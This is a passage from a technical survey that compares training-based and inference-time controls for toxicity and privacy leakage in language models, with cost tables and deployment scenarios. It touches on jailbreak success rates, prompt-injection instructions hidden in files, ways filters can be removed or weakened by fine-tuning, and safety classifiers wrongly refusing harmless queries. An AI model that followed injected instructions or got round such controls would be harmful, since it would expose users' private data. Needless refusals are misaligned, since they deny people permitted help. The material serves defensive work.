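The gradient correction prevents some conflicts during training but does not set a limit on any quality. Banerjee and colleagues describe removing harm as a hard constraint that comes first, but subtracting a harm vector only makes harmful replies less likely. With Llama 3, ProSocialAlign had the best scores on all five test sets. With Mistral, a variant that combined the gradients differently did better on three of them. Another variant, which added up the losses, scored much lower with Llama 3, but it also lacked the harm vector, so the difference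 can't be attributed to the gradient correction alone.

The methods limit different things, and their limits protect users only under certain conditions:

| Method | What the limit applies to | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost on the training prompts | The cost model is accurate, and users send similar prompts |
| SITAlign | Expected score at each token | The estimated scores and multipliers are accurate |
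| InferenceGuard | Total cost of each reply | The cost model is accurate, and the search finds a safe reply |
| LTLA with an automaton | Exact text | The automaton includes every form of the text that matters |
| GCAV | A probe's reading of internal states | A low reading reliably leads to acceptable text |

### Interference between requirements

Zhang and colleagues measured interference by steering a model's replies increasingly toward sports while holding the settings for sentiment and formality fixed. With GCAV, the replies became more sports-related, and sentiment and formality changed little. With ActAdd, an older method that adds vectors of fixed strength, the topic hardly changed, but sentiment and formality shifted considerably. A developer who measured only the topic would have concluded that ActAdd had almost no effect. The experiment covers one model and one combination of properties,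 so it shows that such side effects occur but not how common they are.

Other controls have had similar side effects. General preference training increased leakage in Li and colleagues' models, and control aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness made model replies longer in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments.

Training with differential privacy might also make a model less fair. If it keeps the model from learning rare dialects and facts about small communities, as it did with the rare facts in Ramesh and colleagues' study, the model will serve people who speak those dialects or belong to those communities less well. A developer who uses differential privacy should therefore compare task accuracy across groups before and after training.

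Separate tests of toxicity and leakage can miss these effects. In the four-reply example, the toxicity filter scores perfectly on a toxicity test while the leakage rate rises to 71%. Li and colleagues measured both problems after RLHF, and Cai and colleagues did so with suffix steering, but each group used different prompts for the two problems. None of the inference-time experiments described in this section set separate limits on toxicity and leakage and tested both limits together.

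A joint test would send the same prompts to the base model, a model trained with RLHF and a model with inference-time control. Some prompts should both provoke toxicity and contain private information, such as an angry message about a named colleague whose medical details are in the assistant's context. Testers would then count how many replies are acceptable, only toxic, only leaking, both toxic and leaking, or refusals. This count is needed because separate rates for toxicity and leaks don't determine how many replies have at least one fault. If 2% of replies are toxic and 3% leak, the share with at least one fault could be anywhere from 3% to 5%.

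## Cost, upkeep and choosing a combination

Most of the cost of training comes before deployment, while control during generation adds a cost to every request. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many requests the service handles, how often requirements change and whether people have to label new data.

| Method | Work before launch | Extra cost per request | If the requirement changes | If the base model changes |
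|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Preference pairs or a reward classifier, then a training run | None | New data and a new run | A new run |
| Separate safety classifier | Little, if a suitable one exists | A second model's computation and memory | New instructions or new training | Usually nothing |
| Probe on internal states | Labelled examples and brief training | Very small | New labels and training | New training |
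| Best-of-K | A scorer | K replies instead of one | A new scorer | Usually nothing |
| Controlled decoding | Labelled replies and a scorer | Scoring of candidate tokens | A new threshold or a new scorer | Often a new scorer |
| Fixed steering vector | Contrasting examples | A small calculation at each token | A new strength or a new vector | A new vector |
| Suffix steering | A question | Several drafts and their gradients | A new question | A check that the new model answers the question correctly |
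| Prefix controller | Steered examples and brief training | Very small | New training | New training |

Some scorers stay usable longer than the table suggests. For example, Mudgal and colleagues moved one between related PaLM 2 models. LTLA's hidden Markov model can serve many requirements but imitates only one base model.

### Measured overheads

Steering with a fixed vector slows modern serving software only modestly. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When the server handled many requests together, steering every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one vector reduced tokens per second by 12.3% for short replies and 6.5% for long ones. Using three vectors reduced speed by 19% and 9%. When the server handled one request at a time, a single vector reduced speed by 21% and 16%. The software affects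 speed far more than the method does, since EasySteer produced 11 and 22 times as many tokens per second on long replies as two older research libraries. Tests on a prototype can therefore greatly overstate the slowdown from steering.

A separate scorer takes much more computation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Length Value Model* to control the length of replies, which requires the same kind of computation as controlling toxicity. Scoring the candidates for every token made generation take 4.55 times as long as it did without the scorer. When the program skipped tokens that the language model was already fairly certain about, it scored candidates for only 19.5% of all tokens, and generation took 1.90 times as long as without the scorer. This shortcut would be risky for privacy, because the program would probably skip the digits of a phone number that the model is copying.

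Scorers that reuse the language model's own internal states are faster. Einbinder and colleagues' value filter generated 68.9 tokens per second at its most lenient setting (α = 5%) and 57.4 at α = 65%. Those tests allowed up to 40 candidates per token, but allowing only 10 made no clear difference to safety or helpfulness, so operators can probably use 10. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that LTLA took 1.14 times as long as plain GPT-2, compared with 2 to 3 times for DExperts and GeDi and 40 times for PPLM.

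Restricting tokens can reduce accuracy as well as speed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effects of forcing replies into JSON, a structured data format, by blocking every token that would break it. Throughput fell by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, but accuracy on arithmetic problems dropped by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. A rule that forbids one address would block tokens far less often and should do less damage, but operators should still measure accuracy on their own model with the rule switched on.

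For classifiers, the main question is whether to load a second model. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared separate classifiers with probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each test covered one prompt and the first token of the reply:

| Setup | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Small probe | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
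| Larger probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5, a small separate classifier | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| Llama Guard 3, a large separate classifier | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

The delay matters less for long replies. The extra 97 ms for Llama Guard 3 adds less than 2% to a six-second reply, although the classifier still occupies the memory. The larger probe was also slightly more accurate than ToxicChat-T5 on toxic prompts, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 84.5 compared with 82.2. But when Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probe on a different dataset, it scored only 72.9 on the same prompts. They warn that probes may fail silently on kinds of harm absent from their training data.

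The simplest probes add very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself takes roughly 54 billion, at two operations per parameter.

A cascade combines a classifier that uses little compute with a more accurate one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one in which a probe checks everything and passes only uncertain cases to a prompted language model. Suppose 20 of 100,000 replies are toxic, and the probe flags 16 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless replies, or about 500. Blocking all the flagged replies would annoy many users, but checking them a second time would add only about 0.5% to the total compute, even if each check used as much as writing a reply.

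The range of scores treated as "uncertain" has to suit the classifier. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the toxicity classifier had a threshold of 0.15. With a margin of 0.15 on either side, the cascade sent every text that scored between 0 and 0.30 to the next stage, including most of the harmless ones. The average delay was 75 ms, compared with 59 ms for a margin of 0.05.

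### When training becomes cheaper

If a training round costs T, building an inference-time control costs B and using it adds c to each request, training is cheaper after

N = (T − B) / c

requests. The following example uses invented but plausible prices:

- A training round costs $12,000, of which $10,000 pays for 10,000 preference pairs and $2,000 for computation and testing.
- Building any of the inference-time controls costs $2,000, with another model supplying the labels.
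- A million uncontrolled replies cost $100 to generate, and this cost rises in proportion to the measured slowdown.

| Control | Extra cost per million replies | Replies after which training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering vector (7% more time) | $7 | 1.4 billion |
| LTLA (14%) | $14 | 710 million |
| Separate scorer, some tokens skipped (90%) | $90 | 110 million |
| Separate scorer at every token (355%) | $355 | 28 million |
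| Best-of-16 (1,500%) | $1,500 | 6.7 million |

These figures depend mostly on the cost of human labels. If the developer rewards low toxicity with an existing classifier, as Lu and colleagues did, the training round also costs $2,000 and is cheaper from the first request. A larger model also lowers the break-even point, because each slower reply costs more while the labels cost the same, although its training run is more expensive.

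Frequent changes favour control during generation. Take a service that handles 10 million requests a month for two years and could use the separate scorer that skips some tokens:

| Requirement | Total cost of training | Total cost of the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | $12,000 | $23,600 |
| Strictness changes every month | $58,000 | $23,600 |
| Definition changes every month | $288,000 | $69,600 |

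In the second row, the developer reuses the preference pairs and pays only for 24 training runs, while the scorer needs only a new threshold. In the third row, both training and the scorer need new labels every month. Training would then be cheaper only if the service handled more than 110 million requests a month.

The calculation assumes that both options work equally well. It also leaves out delay, which may rule out best-of-K or suffix steering (nearly a minute per reply in Cai and colleagues' test) for live conversation, regardless of cost.

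### Who can remove a control

A decoding rule is part of the program that runs the model, so if a developer publishes only the weights, anyone can run them without the scorer, filter or steering vector. The developer can publish these too, but each recipient decides whether to use them.

Trained behaviour remains when a model's weights are shared, but recipients can weaken it through later fine-tuning, often without meaning to. Similarly, training on unrelated facts made memorised addresses easier to extract. The only way to protect private data from every later user is to keep it out of training.

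In a hosted service, an output filter can outlast the model's trained restraint. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model but keep the weights on their own servers. A customer's training data may then weaken the trained restraint, while the provider's output filter keeps running unchanged. A filter that reads only text is safest here, since fine-tuning also alters the internal states that a probe relies on. The provider's staff can still switch off any filter in the settings, so the provider should test the live service with known prompts every day.

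### What developers do in 2026

Large developers combine training with several later checks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI filters the training data for its flagship model to reduce personal information, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers in production. In a separate account of the launch, OpenAI also describes offline detection, which looks for misuse after the event. Its summary of the training content for the EU's AI Act also mentions removing duplicates. OpenAI claims only to reduce personal information in the training data, so customers should not assume that the model has memorised none.

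OpenAI tests Astra's safety mainly without the production classifiers, which shows what training achieves alone. On difficult prompts from real use, Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% show why OpenAI keeps the classifiers, though cyberattacks are a different problem from toxic text.

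Anthropic has made its classifiers much cheaper to run. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how AI companies screen their traffic, reports that an early version cut the success rate of attacks designed to bypass safety training from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the computing cost. In the later system, a linear probe screens all traffic, and a stronger combination of probe and classifier examines whatever it flags. Anthropic estimates the extra cost at about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. At that rate, a service with 10 million harmless queries would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them.

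A toxicity filter should have similarly low overhead, but its error rates may differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its probes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where ordinary conversations seldom come close to prohibited content. Rudeness and personal details are common in harmless conversations, so a classifier for them will probably make more mistakes.

Some checks run too late to prevent a leak. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a slower model that assesses content, separately from the reply to avoid delaying it. OpenAI can then act against an abusive account, but a user may already have read someone's phone number.

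### A hosted chatbot with a fixed toxicity policy

The operator of a busy public chatbot should train the model against toxicity and add a cascade for the replies that are still toxic. Training suits such a chatbot because its content policy rarely changes and it handles enough requests to repay the initial cost. An existing classifier can supply the reward, but the cascade should use a different one, so that the two don't miss the same toxic replies.

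An operator who can only reach the model through another company's interface may be unable to train it or use probes. The practical choice is then to run a text classifier on each finished reply and fall back on best-of-K when a reply fails.

If the cascade blocks a larger share of replies after a model update, while users send the same kinds of prompts, the update has probably weakened the trained behaviour. A steady share doesn't rule out a problem, because it excludes the toxic replies that the cascade misses, so the operator should also have people read a random sample of the replies that passed. If they find more toxic replies than before and the blocked share hasn't changed, the classifier needs retraining.

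### A service whose customers set different limits

A company that sells one model to schools, game studios and law firms can't train a separate version for every policy. It should use one moderately trained model and set a value-filtered decoding threshold for each customer. A steering vector with adjustable strength is an alternative, because Xu and colleagues' software lets each request have its own steering settings.

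The shared model must be no stricter than the most permissive customer wants. A filter only removes options, so it can make a lenient model stricter for a school, but it can't make a strict model write a villain's insults for a game studio. Training should prevent the few outputs that no customer may allow, such as threats against real people.

Training can also work if there are only a few levels. OpenAI trained Astra to apply tighter limits to users who are known or predicted to be under 18, and to refuse more when the system flags a user as high-risk. This avoids the cost of a scorer, but each new level requires more training, so it doesn't suit customers who want to adjust their own limits.

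The company should calibrate each threshold on that customer's own traffic, since a limit that holds for a law firm may not hold for a game studio. Customers with strict limits also cost more to serve because generation is slower. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, speed fell from 68.9 tokens per second at the most lenient setting to 44.7 at the strictest, so each token took 54% longer.

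The filter is failing when it often finds no acceptable token and takes the least bad one. In the same tests, this fallback rate was 0.5% at the most lenient setting and 68% at the strictest. A customer whose rate climbs like that needs a lower threshold or a different base model. Another sign of failure is that one customer receives many more complaints about altered or refused replies than others with the same nominal limit.

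### An assistant that reads confidential files

For an assistant that searches a company's files and drafts emails, the first protection is to limit what reaches the model. If a user isn't allowed to open a colleague's medical file, the search program should not retrieve it. The model then never receives the file, so nothing it does later can reveal it.

Some files will contain both useful and private details, so the model also has to judge what to pass on. The operator should start with a model that does well on a test of contextual privacy, such as PrivacyLens, and instruct it to share only what the recipient needs. In Huang and colleagues' tests, readers could still infer many facts despite such an instruction. Before an email leaves the company, a second model should therefore read the draft along with the recipient's name and role and try to guess what the files contain. The operator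 can accept a few seconds' delay, since nobody is waiting for each word. A person should also approve any email that contains health or salary information.

Toxicity training does little for this assistant, and a block list of secrets would create another confidential file to protect. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that the internal states stored for probes may also contain sensitive information from the prompts, so the operator should delete them soon after use.

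Files can also contain instructions written by an attacker, such as a line telling the assistant to send a document elsewhere. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator should therefore limit which addresses the assistant can write to, rather than rely on training alone.

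To detect leaks, the operator can plant invented records in the files, such as a fictitious employee with an unusual illness, and regularly give the assistant tasks that don't require those records. The controls are failing if a planted detail appears in a draft, or if the second model guesses it more often than it would without the record. A sudden fall in completed tasks is also a warning, because the assistant may have started to withhold information that people need. The operator should repeat the test after every model update or round of fine-tuning.
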